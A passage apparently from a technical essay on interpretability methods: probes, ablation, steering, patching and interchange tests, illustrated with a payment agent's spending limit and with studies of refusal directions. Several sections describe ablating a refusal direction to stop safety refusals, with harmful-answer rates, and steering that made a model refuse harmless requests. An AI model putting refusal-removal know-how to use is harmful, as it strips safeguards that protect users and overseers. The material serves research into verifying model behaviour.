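Still, a probe can pass one test of this kind and fail the next. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) clearly beat a text-only classifier on XSTest, which has alarming words in both safe and unsafe prompts. On OR-Bench, a set made by a different group, they flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. The threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts on XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic ones on OR-Bench. Wang and colleagues also used a fixed threshold, so part of the collapse they reported may be a shift in scores rather than a loss of information. That distinction matters little to a company that has to set a threshold before it sees the new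 data.

Probes can also fail on long inputs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing designs that worked on short inputs did not carry over to long ones. Fixing this took both a new design and more varied training data, and Google then used such probes to detect misuse of Gemini. A payment probe validated on single invoices would need the same check at the four-hundredth invoice.

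### Harmful, judged harmful, refused

Even a probe that passes these controls may be detecting a related concept instead of the intended one. Whether a request is harmful, whether the model judges it harmful, and whether the model will refuse it are separate questions. In ordinary test data their answers nearly always agree, because the model recognises the harmful requests and refuses them.

Labels can hide whether a signal represents a property of the input or the model's response to it. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses a common method to compute a "refusal direction", taking the difference between mean activations on 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. The calculation doesn't use whether the model refused any of them. The payment model has the same problem. If it refuses every over-limit invoice in the training set, a probe for r may instead detect the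 coming refusal. Erasing that signal would then turn refusals into payments without showing that the model had refused because of the limit.

Separating harmfulness from refusal requires examples where the two disagree. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, for two Llama models and one Qwen model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the reply. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests had activations like those of other harmful requests. At the last formatting token, their activations resembled those of accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. So the activations group by harmfulness at the end of the request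 and by refusal a few tokens later.

The difference of means at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2 their cosine similarity averages about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. Directions from different token positions might differ for reasons unrelated to the concepts, so the low similarity is only weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao and colleagues got better evidence by asking the model, after each request, whether the request could cause harm, to which it should reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left "No" in place. The refusal direction may favour "No" anyway, since "No" is itself a kind of refusal. But on harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No",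 while subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

Later work supports the separation but disagrees about how the two connect. *HARC* (2026) finds the same structure in five model families, but the similarity between the two directions changes from layer to layer. When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them, though the other two models refused far fewer. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), even very large increases along a harm-recognition direction produced no additional refusals, but the prompts were ambiguous rather than plainly harmless. It remains unclear whether the link from harm to refusal depends on the model, the prompts or the method used to find the direction.

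Fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests without much changing the harmfulness signal in its activations. Zhao and colleagues trained models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the signal barely changed. A probe for harmfulness would have given the same reassuring result before and after the fine-tuning.

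### Readable and used

A probe that passes every control shows that r is readable from the activations. It can't distinguish model A, which obeys the limit, from model B, which ignores it. More invoices or a better probe won't help, because the two models differ only in what they do with r afterwards.

This gap has long been a concern in the probing literature. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's shortcomings, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) cites it for the point that high probe accuracy does not necessarily mean the network uses the information. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information a probe had found and observed the effect on the task. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the task depended on that information.

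Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, unused information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from a speech model tuned to identify speakers. A probe could recover speech sounds from its top layers fairly well, although those sounds accounted for a negligible share of the variation in the activations.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a probe relies on with those that affect the model's answer. The probe distinguished true from false statements using the activations of Gemma 2 9B, which was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by the probe's weight on them and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the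 top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 features from both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

The contrast between 27% and 6% overstates the result. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The overlap of 12 is also about twenty times what we would expect by chance. The probe's features therefore have some influence on the answer, but a high weight in the probe is a poor guide to which ones matter. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) likewise reports that in two smaller models, the features behind a probe's score are mostly different from those that drive the text the model writes.

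*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes close to the contrast between A and B for refusal. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, a probe separated moral from neutral content with 100% accuracy at every training stage examined. Removing the refusal direction reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero, but the probe still scored 100% and the model's moral judgements hardly changed. Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between matched requests and found that refusal responded to a single harm direction, while moral judgement drew on much more. This causal result rests on 42 pairs of requests in one model, and a less thorough check on Llama suggested that its refusals draw on broad moral content.

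*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows that a probe's success on cases where the model goes wrong doesn't establish that the model ignores the information the probe finds. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer picked the right answer out of about fifty candidates in 73.9% of cases where the model had given a wrong one, and the paper describes the information as "present but not used". But suppose the payment model takes whichever action scores higher. "Pay" scores 5 on every invoice, while "refuse" scores 1 on a permitted invoice and 4 on an over-limit one. The model always pays, and a probe for r is right every time, just as with B. Yet r has raised the score for refusing by 3, which is not enough to change the decision, whereas in B it would not have raised the score at all. A small adjustment to the scores would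 therefore fix this model but not B.

### When the search finds nothing

If a researcher can't find r with any probe, they may have looked in the wrong layer. Zhao and colleagues found strong refusal signals in the early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen 2, but only in the later layers of Llama 2. Someone who searched only the early layers of Llama 2 might have concluded that the model had no strong refusal signal.

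The result of a test can also depend on the token at which the activations are read. Reblitz-Richardson found that just before the reply, where OLMo 3 determines whether to refuse, the activations vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 40 at the tokens of the request. At this token, even known moral directions failed his test for whether a direction lies among the model's moral directions. They scored 0.40–0.47, while 5% of comparable random directions scored above 0.557. A negative result there would therefore have been uninformative, which he discovered only because he tried the test on directions that should pass.

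Sometimes a search fails because of the method used. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that on one dataset some of its probes failed to train reliably in either of two models, and warns that "a probe that does not train is not a null". A linear probe can also miss a property that the network encodes non-linearly. A search through sparse autoencoder entries can fail where a simple probe succeeds, as happened with harmful intent in Gemma.

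For the payment model, the researcher can check the method by running the same search for something the activations surely contain, such as the currency. If the search can't find that either, the method is at fault. If it finds the currency, the amount and the limit at many layers and tokens but never finds r, the researcher has some reason to doubt that the model represents r in a form a linear probe can read. The model might still compare the amount with the limit at a later token, when it starts to write the tool call.

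## Testing whether the representation changes what the model does

To tell model A from model B, a researcher changes r while the model runs and checks whether the payment changes. The two-number example from the probe calculation is small enough to work through by hand. The direction for "over the limit" was d = (0.6, 0.8), and the midpoint between permitted and over-limit invoices was 3.7. A new invoice had activations x = (2, 4) and scored d · x = 4.4. Suppose someone has requested the payment, A's later layers refuse whenever the score is above 3.7, and B's later layers don't use the score.

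### Four edits to one invoice

An *ablation* removes the direction from the activations:

x′ = x − (d · x)d.

Here it subtracts 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52) and leaves (−0.64, 0.48), which scores 0.

*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction:

x′ = x + αd.

With α = −3, the result is (0.2, 1.6), which scores 1.4.

*Activation patching* overwrites the activations with those from another run, called the source:

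x′ = x_s.

If the source is the permitted invoice with activations (1, 1), the score again becomes 1.4. But patching also replaces everything else stored at that layer and token, such as information about the vendor.

An *interchange intervention* copies only the part that supposedly carries r:

x′ = x + (d · x_s − d · x)d.

The source's score is 1.4, so the edit lowers the score by 3 to match it, giving (0.2, 1.6). The edit doesn't change the component perpendicular to d.

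| Invoice | Edit | New activations | Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-limit (2, 4) | none | (2, 4) | 4.4 | refuses | pays |
| Over-limit | ablation | (−0.64, 0.48) | 0 | pays | pays |
| Over-limit | steering, α = −3 | (0.2, 1.6) | 1.4 | pays | pays |
| Over-limit | patching from (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | pays | pays |
| Over-limit | interchange with (1, 1) | (0.2, 1.6) | 1.4 | pays | pays |
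| Permitted (1, 1) | none | (1, 1) | 1.4 | pays | pays |
| Permitted | steering, α = 3 | (2.8, 3.4) | 4.4 | refuses | pays |
| Permitted | interchange with (2, 4) | (2.8, 3.4) | 4.4 | refuses | pays |

The ablation tests *necessity* and shows that A needs the direction to refuse this invoice. Steering the permitted invoice upwards tests *sufficiency* and shows that the direction is enough to cause a refusal when the rest of the invoice stays the same. Patching tests whether this layer and token carry whatever makes the two runs end differently. The interchange tests whether the model's behaviour matches a proposed algorithm, in which the rule h predicts the model's action from the source invoice's value of r.

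Ablation sets the score to 0, but no invoice in the example produced that value. The permitted invoices scored 1.4 and 1.0. A real network may therefore react to the unusual value rather than to the missing information. Researchers can replace the score with its average instead. An interchange uses a score that a real input produced, although combining it with the rest of the vector may still create a vector the network has never processed.

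### Measuring agreement and the share of an effect

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of interchange tests in which the edited network and the edited algorithm give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that answers all four possible inputs correctly but has an interchange accuracy of only 81.25%. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and the algorithm has two internal variables to swap, so there are 32 tests, and the network fails six. Eight of the 32 tests swap an input with itself. In these cases, as Geiger and colleagues note, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy, so a network that answers correctly passes automatically. The network scores 75% on the other 24 tests.

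A researcher can also search for the direction whose interchanges agree best with the algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced this method, called *distributed alignment search*, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to the language model Alpaca. Because the search optimises the test score, the researcher should report accuracy on invoices that the search did not use.

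Accuracy counts outputs, but a *mediator* may carry only part of an effect. Let Y be the model's score for refusing minus its score for paying. The total effect of exceeding the limit is the change in Y when a $720 invoice replaces a $300 one. The part that passes through R is the change in Y when the invoice stays at $300 and the researcher gives R its value from the $720 run. The mediator's share is therefore

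[Y($300; R ← R($720)) − Y($300)] / [Y($720) − Y($300)].

Suppose Y is −4 for the $300 invoice, +4 for the $720 invoice, and +2 after the edit. The edit raises Y by 6 of the 8 points between the two invoices, so R carries 75% of the effect. The edit turns the payment into a refusal even though a quarter of the effect reaches the output by another route. Starting from the $720 invoice and giving R its $300 value may produce a different share, because routes can interact. A careful report therefore includes both results.

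Recording Y also helps identify the model that always pays even though r raises its score for refusing. Setting r to false lowers that score but doesn't change the action, so a researcher who recorded only the action would mistake this model for B.

### Controls for an edit

Almost any large enough change will disturb a network, so the researcher repeats the experiment with random directions at the same layers and tokens, changing the activations by the same amount. In steering, α sets the size of the change. Ablation is harder to match because the size depends on how much of the activation vector lies along the removed direction. Qwen 2.5 7B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so a random direction typically carries about 1.7% of a vector's length, and removing it does almost nothing. A direction that separates two groups of inputs may carry far more.

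Tiwari and colleagues tested a truth probe by removing sparse-autoencoder features. As a control, they removed the same number of random features, which flipped only 1% of the answers. That small effect is unsurprising because removing the random features barely changed the model's next-token probabilities. The comparison with probe-only features is therefore more informative.

An edit that makes the model produce gibberish also stops it refusing, so the researcher must check that the output is still well formed. Tiwari and colleagues checked whether the model still answered "True" or "False", and it always did. For the payment agent, the tool call should remain valid, and the vendor and currency should stay the same. Answers to unrelated questions shouldn't change either.

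The last control is to count what the edit breaks as well as what it repairs. An edit that makes the agent refuse everything prevents every wrongful payment but also blocks every legitimate one. A test by Tiwari and colleagues shows why the direction of each change matters. They removed 16 shared features from a model instructed to deceive and tested it on 800 statements. The edit changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy didn't rise above the original 40%. The features do influence the answer, but removing them makes the model answer "False" more often without making it more accurate.

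### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the best-known use of these methods in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took the mean activations on 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the mean on 128 harmless ones, which gave a candidate direction for every layer and each formatting token between the request and the reply. They then used separate validation prompts to choose one direction per model that stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, with as little other change as possible.

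Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they ablated the direction at every layer and token, the models refused far fewer of 100 new harmful instructions and wrote unsafe answers instead. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. They conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

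The ablation had small side effects. The researchers wrote it permanently into the weights and ran standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For every model except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, all scores on these tests stayed within the 99% confidence interval of the original model's scores. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently, perhaps because some of its topics are close to ones that models refuse to discuss.

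The claim that refusal needs this direction looks weaker for Llama 2. On the 159 tasks of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the edited 7B model gave harmful answers to 79.9% without a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and 22.6% with its default one. For the 70B model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Some of the other answers may have been neither refusals nor harmful, but the edit had much less effect when the system prompt was present. The claim therefore applies to a range of inputs, and any description of that range needs to include the system prompt.

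Arditi and colleagues present their work as an existence proof and admit that they don't know what the direction means. It might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) later computed a direction in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B from prompts the models had refused and prompts they hadn't, so the labels at least concern refusal. It used the same two edits to check that the direction behaved as expected.

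Other follow-ups dispute that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of directions that control it. A cone contains every non-negative weighted combination of a few basic directions. Larger models appeared to have cones with more dimensions.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal or non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't perform. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. When the researchers ablated the safety direction, refusals of unsafe requests collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of the incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanizing requests. Ablating a direction computed from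 a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal much more broadly. The original result therefore shows how to switch off safety refusals but doesn't explain refusal in general.

### The clinical triage study

Basu and colleagues wanted to make a model act on hazards it had missed, which is harder than switching a behaviour off. In its written answers, Qwen 2.5 7B had caught 65 of the 144 hazards, and a second model, Steerling-8B, had caught 51. Steerling passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down.

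The researchers tried four methods. In Steerling, they changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard and tested the change on the 132 physician-written hazards, of which the model had caught 47. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 14 and raised the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in the caught cases. The other two methods, at layers 22 and 23 of Qwen, each added the direction from the mean activation for missed hazards to the mean activation for caught hazards. Basu and colleagues call the edit at layer 22 activation patching, but it is steering in the sense used here.

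| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to a high natural level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features at 1 or 2 times their average | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
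| Qwen, layer 22 direction, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The best intervention corrected 24% of the cases where the model had missed a hazard, but made it miss 6% of the hazards it had caught. Basu and colleagues infer that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards, that current methods can't reliably turn this knowledge into action, and that steering a model while it runs may have fundamental limits.

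The probe is weaker evidence of knowledge than its AUROC of 0.982 suggests, partly because it may have detected who wrote the text. The paper mentions the small number of hazards among the real patient messages as a limitation, but doesn't report the probe's score for each source separately. The probe already reached an AUROC of 0.964 at layer 0, using activations averaged over all the words. Very little computation has happened by then, so vocabulary alone may account for most of the probe's success.

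The number of misses by the model is also uncertain. A program marked an answer as catching the hazard if it contained phrases such as "call your doctor" or "contact your provider". But the instructions told the model that a care coordinator had shared the message, so a sensible answer might say to contact the *patient's* provider, which the program didn't count. With a better list of phrases, Qwen's hit rate rose from 45% to 73%, leaving 39 misses instead of 79.

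Basu and colleagues built the steering direction by sorting the hazards with the faulty list and subtracting one group's average from the other's. If about half of the supposed misses were correct answers in the third person, the direction may partly represent the difference between "your doctor" and "the patient's doctor". Steering along it could then change a pronoun and be counted as correcting a miss. Basu and colleagues overlook this when they say that the list's flaw doesn't bias the comparison because it affects steered and unsteered answers equally. They also computed the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it.

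The choice of direction matters more for the question of transmission. The layer 23 edit uses the direction that separates caught from missed hazards, not the one that separates hazards from benign cases, and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.50. A failure of this edit therefore gives little evidence about whether Qwen's hazard signal affects the answer.

The autoencoder edit did target hazard features, but the autoencoder was poor. It had 16,384 features and was trained on only 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature. On average, 1,455 features (about 9%) were active at once, although an autoencoder of this kind is meant to use only a few at a time. The paper acknowledges that more data might isolate hazard features better. The edit changed no outcomes in any condition, including with random features, which the paper attributes to later layers compensating for the edit. However,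 the edit may never have taken effect. A random direction of strength 1 at layer 23 changed 14 of the same 144 outcomes, so a researcher should confirm that the activations at layer 14 changed before accepting the paper's explanation.

Steering may not have caused all of those 14 changes. Basu and colleagues set the baseline with random sampling on and ran the direction experiments with it off. If they compared the steered answers with that baseline, the change in sampling alone would have altered some answers. A run at strength zero would have measured this, but the strengths they list start at 0.5. They don't mention switching sampling off for Steerling. If it stayed on, that might explain why setting random concepts to zero "corrected" 26 misses.

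The results omit the number of false alarms under steering. Without steering, Qwen correctly dismissed 216 benign cases. The best edit led it to detect a net 15 more hazards, but would have added as many false alarms if it changed the answer in 7% of those benign cases. The results also lack a random control at strength 10, because the researchers reached their four-hour computing limit. At strength 5, the layer 23 direction gained a net 10 cases while the random direction lost a net 6, which suggests that the layer 23 direction has some specific effect.

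The edits, as performed in this study, repaired few of the recorded errors. This doesn't establish that Qwen encodes information about nearly every hazard and fails to use it. Some misses may reflect the model's threshold for raising an alarm. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) examined emergency triage and found that the lack of any instruction about how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms could explain much of a deployed tool's unsafe behaviour. Plain-language instructions about that trade-off changed the decisions of capable models.

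### When steering fails

An edit may fail because the probe found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens when a probe fits a numerical target by least squares. If we describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with each other, the probe's weight on a component is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n),

where c is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. A component with c = 1 and σ² = 4 then gets a weight of 0.25. Another that hardly varies, with c = 0.001 and σ² = 0.0001, gets a weight of 10 and dominates the direction, even if its tiny covariance is accidental. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

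Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, using 8,000 prompts about people's birth years. They took the value along a direction from a run about one person, put it into a run about another, and measured how far the predicted decade was from the first person's decade. The mean squared error was 13.7 both with no edit and with the ordinary probe's direction. It fell to 7.1 with a penalised probe's direction and to 6.4 with a direction from distributed alignment search. So the model does use information about birth year, but testing only the ordinary probe's direction would have suggested that it doesn't. They chose the penalty strength, λ, by its effect in this same test, so the 7.1 may be slightly too low.

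Testing a probe on new data doesn't always reveal whether the model uses the direction the probe found. On Llama, the ordinary probe did much worse on new prompts, which would have been a warning. In a small transformer, though, the ordinary probe predicted held-out cases better than the penalised probe did, but intervening along the ordinary probe's direction still had almost no effect.

Steering may also be too weak to change the action. Steering the permitted invoice at (1, 1) with α = 1 raises its score to 2.4, which is still below 3.7, so model A pays and looks just like B. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models that told the truth to allies and lied to rivals in a game. Steering at strengths from 5 to 40 changed none of the answers, but patching in activations from a conversation with an ally flipped at least 95% of them. Patching carries over everything that differs between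 the conversations, so it doesn't prove that a truth direction caused the flips. But it does show that the activations affected the answers, which the steering test failed to detect. In the same experiments, an ablation was uninformative because the information survived it.

An edit may also fail because the researcher edited the wrong place. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, a full probe scored close to its maximum at every layer, while the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5. Choosing autoencoder features because people can interpret them doesn't help much either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 sparse autoencoders and found a rank correlation of only about 0.3 between how interpretable they were and how well they steered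 the model. A backup mechanism may also take over when an edit disables the usual one.

The currency check for failed searches also works for failed edits, provided the edits are similar in strength. Suppose interchanging the invoice's currency changes the currency in the tool call, but interchanging r never changes the action or even the scores for paying and refusing. This is reasonable evidence that r doesn't affect the action through the edited direction, though it may do so through another.

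### When steering works

Steering can also succeed in a model that never uses r. Model B could have an unrelated fraud check that refuses when the second activation number exceeds 10, a value none of the five invoices comes near. Steering the permitted invoice with α = 12 changes its activations to (8.2, 10.6), which triggers the fraud check, so B refuses. Without steering, B still pays every over-limit invoice. Interchanging scores among the five invoices never raises the second number above 7, so that test correctly shows no effect.

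Emneby and colleagues limited the same risk in Llama by copying only values that other real prompts had produced. A patch can still work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

The refusal experiments suggest that real models have a similar problem. Adding any of Joad and colleagues' 11 directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, at nearly the same rates for every direction. Even a direction computed from incomplete questions made the model refuse harmful requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification. If a payment agent refuses after a researcher adds the supposed direction for r, the researcher may likewise have found a general way to cause refusals. Joad and colleagues say they use the edits to test whether the directions are relevant, not to establish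 that the directions mediate refusal.

Testing whether the model normally uses r therefore requires editing r in both directions and by natural amounts. Lowering r should make the agent pay an invoice it would have refused *because of the limit*, but not one it would have refused because it suspected fraud. Raising r should have no effect when nobody has requested a payment, since h returns "refuse" anyway. A general push towards paying or refusing would fail the fraud test. Model A should pass both tests.

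### Usefulness as a standard

In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability by the decisions and improvements it makes possible. They object that researchers tend to compare interpretability methods only with each other. They argue that a steering method should be compared with ordinary alternatives, such as a better prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning, which often did better on a benchmark they cite. They also ask that an intervention change the intended computation as predicted, work across models and varied inputs, and leave unrelated abilities intact.

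By these criteria the triage study is incomplete. Basu and colleagues tried a safety-focused prompt on Steerling, but they present its result only in a chart and describe no such test for Qwen. They used one task and didn't measure how steering affected benign cases. The study does carry out the proposed repair on a realistic problem instead of merely suggesting it, as Orgad and colleagues also request, so its negative results are useful despite the flaws.

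Some researchers reject usefulness as the goal. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven work because nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. They agree that exploratory work has value, and ask only that the field keep track of what people can do with its findings.

If a prompt prevents more wrongful payments than steering does, the company should use the prompt, but that comparison doesn't show a verifier whether r controls the payment. An edit could also fix many errors by making the agent refuse more often for any reason. Of the criteria Orgad and colleagues list, a verifier therefore most needs evidence that the edit causes the predicted changes and leaves unrelated behaviour intact. They also recognise that verification requires more than useful edits. They describe the question of whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model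 contains no dangerous mechanism as "currently largely unsolved", even when the weights are public.

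## Ruling out other explanations and other routes

Suppose the payment model passes both tests. Lowering r makes it pay invoices it had refused because of the limit, raising r makes it refuse, and its other behaviour stays the same. An auditor could still be wrong about why the edits worked, because a different explanation may predict the same results. The auditor's explanation could also be correct but incomplete, if the model has another way to make a payment.

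### Any network, any algorithm

Every interchange test relies on a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. In the worked examples, the map was a direction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible map is allowed, however complicated, almost any algorithm will match almost any network.

For example, suppose model A holds two numbers, r and p, at some layer. r is 1 for an over-limit invoice and 0 otherwise, and p is 1 if the invoice number is odd. Someone has requested every payment. The later layers make the model refuse whenever r exceeds ½, and they don't use p.

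A roundabout algorithm could compute u = r ⊕ p, where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. It then recovers r as u ⊕ p and refuses if r is 1. This algorithm chooses the right action for every invoice, but A never computes u. A researcher can still test the algorithm by using the map φ(r, p) = (r ⊕ p, p), copying u from one invoice to another, and translating back with φ⁻¹(u, p) = (u ⊕ p, p).

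| Edited invoice (r, p) | Source invoice (r, p) | Copied u | Activations after the edit | Algorithm predicts | Model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300, even (0, 0) | $300, odd (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | refuse | refuses |
| $300, even (0, 0) | $720, odd (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | pay | pays |
| $720, odd (1, 1) | $720, even (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | pay | pays |

In the first row, two permitted invoices combine to produce a refusal. In the third row, two over-limit invoices combine to produce a payment. This is an absurd description of A, yet A matches the algorithm on these and every other pair because the map converts the edited u back into an r that A can use.

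No direction can do this. Copying the value along the unit direction (cos θ, sin θ) from (0, 1) into (0, 0) makes the first number cos θ · sin θ = ½ sin 2θ, which never exceeds ½, so A pays where the algorithm predicts a refusal.

The theorem says that a perfectly matching map exists for every algorithm and network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
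- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

No two inputs share the same activations, so the map can identify each input from its activations and assign the values the algorithm would compute for it. A swap then creates a combination of values that may not belong to any real input. For each such combination, the map returns activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map therefore contains the whole algorithm as a lookup table, and the network only has to give each input distinct activations and be able to produce each output.

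Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for untrained transformers if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail, because some networks have outputs that no activations can produce.

A map that exists may still be impossible to learn, so the paper also tests trained maps. Its small network took four vectors and reported whether the first two and the last two were both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. With linear maps, agreement with the expected algorithm fell substantially at the third layer, which suggests that the intermediate results become hard to reach there. With a non-linear map, agreement was nearly perfect at every layer. A non-linear map also achieved more than 80% agreement on networks with random, untrained weights, where chance is 50%. One algorithm, which copies the first vector, stayed at around 50% with every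 map. The paper attributes this to the trained map's limited capacity.

The other experiment used open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two largest models learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most complex map, the algorithm matched it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. With a linear map, the match improved roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

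A network can agree with an algorithm for a task it can't do, because copying from a different input nearly always changes the activations, and the map can then redirect them towards the right answer. If the researcher edits nothing, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the network gives its own wrong answer. The researcher therefore needs to measure accuracy without edits as well as interchange accuracy. Model B fails on its first unedited over-limit invoice, whatever map the researcher uses.

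Another check is to hold out whole sets of values, not just individual examples. The maps worked on new sentences, but agreement was low when the sentences used names absent from the map's training data. A lookup table would also fail this test, because it has no entries for new names. For the payment model, a researcher should hold out whole ranges of amounts and limits, because a map could pass on new invoices by memorising familiar values.

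The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss a variable the network encodes non-linearly, but unrestricted maps make the test meaningless. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and they point out that researchers studying probes never settled the same question.

### Several explanations at once

Even strict rules about maps can leave more than one possible explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. They looked for *circuits*, subsets of a network's components that reproduce a behaviour, and for algorithms that match the network under interventions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several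 algorithms could also match the same network, and a single algorithm could match it in several places. By the field's usual tests, then, these explanations were not *identifiable*, the statistical term for a quantity whose value can be settled by the available type of evidence.

How much this matters to a company depends on where the surviving explanations disagree. If every test invoice is for $300 or $720, then "refuses above $500" and "refuses above $600" fit equally well, with or without edits. They disagree about a $550 invoice, so the auditor should test one. If two explanations predict the same action on every input and differ only in whether r first appears in layer 14 or 15, the auditor can accept the payment rule without choosing between them.

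### A swap that wakes a dormant route

Steering could make model B refuse by triggering an unrelated fraud check. Interchanges with natural values avoided this, but Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that an interchange along an ordinary linear direction can also activate a part of the network that plays no role in normal runs.

Suppose the layer under study holds two numbers, x₁ and x₂. x₁ equals r, but no later layer uses it. x₂ is 0 on every real invoice, but changing it would affect later layers. The model computes r + 2x₂, using a copy of r from elsewhere, and refuses if the result exceeds ½. An over-limit invoice has activations (1, 0) and a permitted one has (0, 0). The researcher copies the component along d = (1, 1)/√2 between the two invoices' activations.

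| What the researcher copies | Permitted invoice, copying from over-limit | Over-limit invoice, copying from permitted |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | pays | refuses |
| x₂ alone | pays | refuses |
| both numbers in full | pays | refuses |
| only the value along d | refuses | pays |

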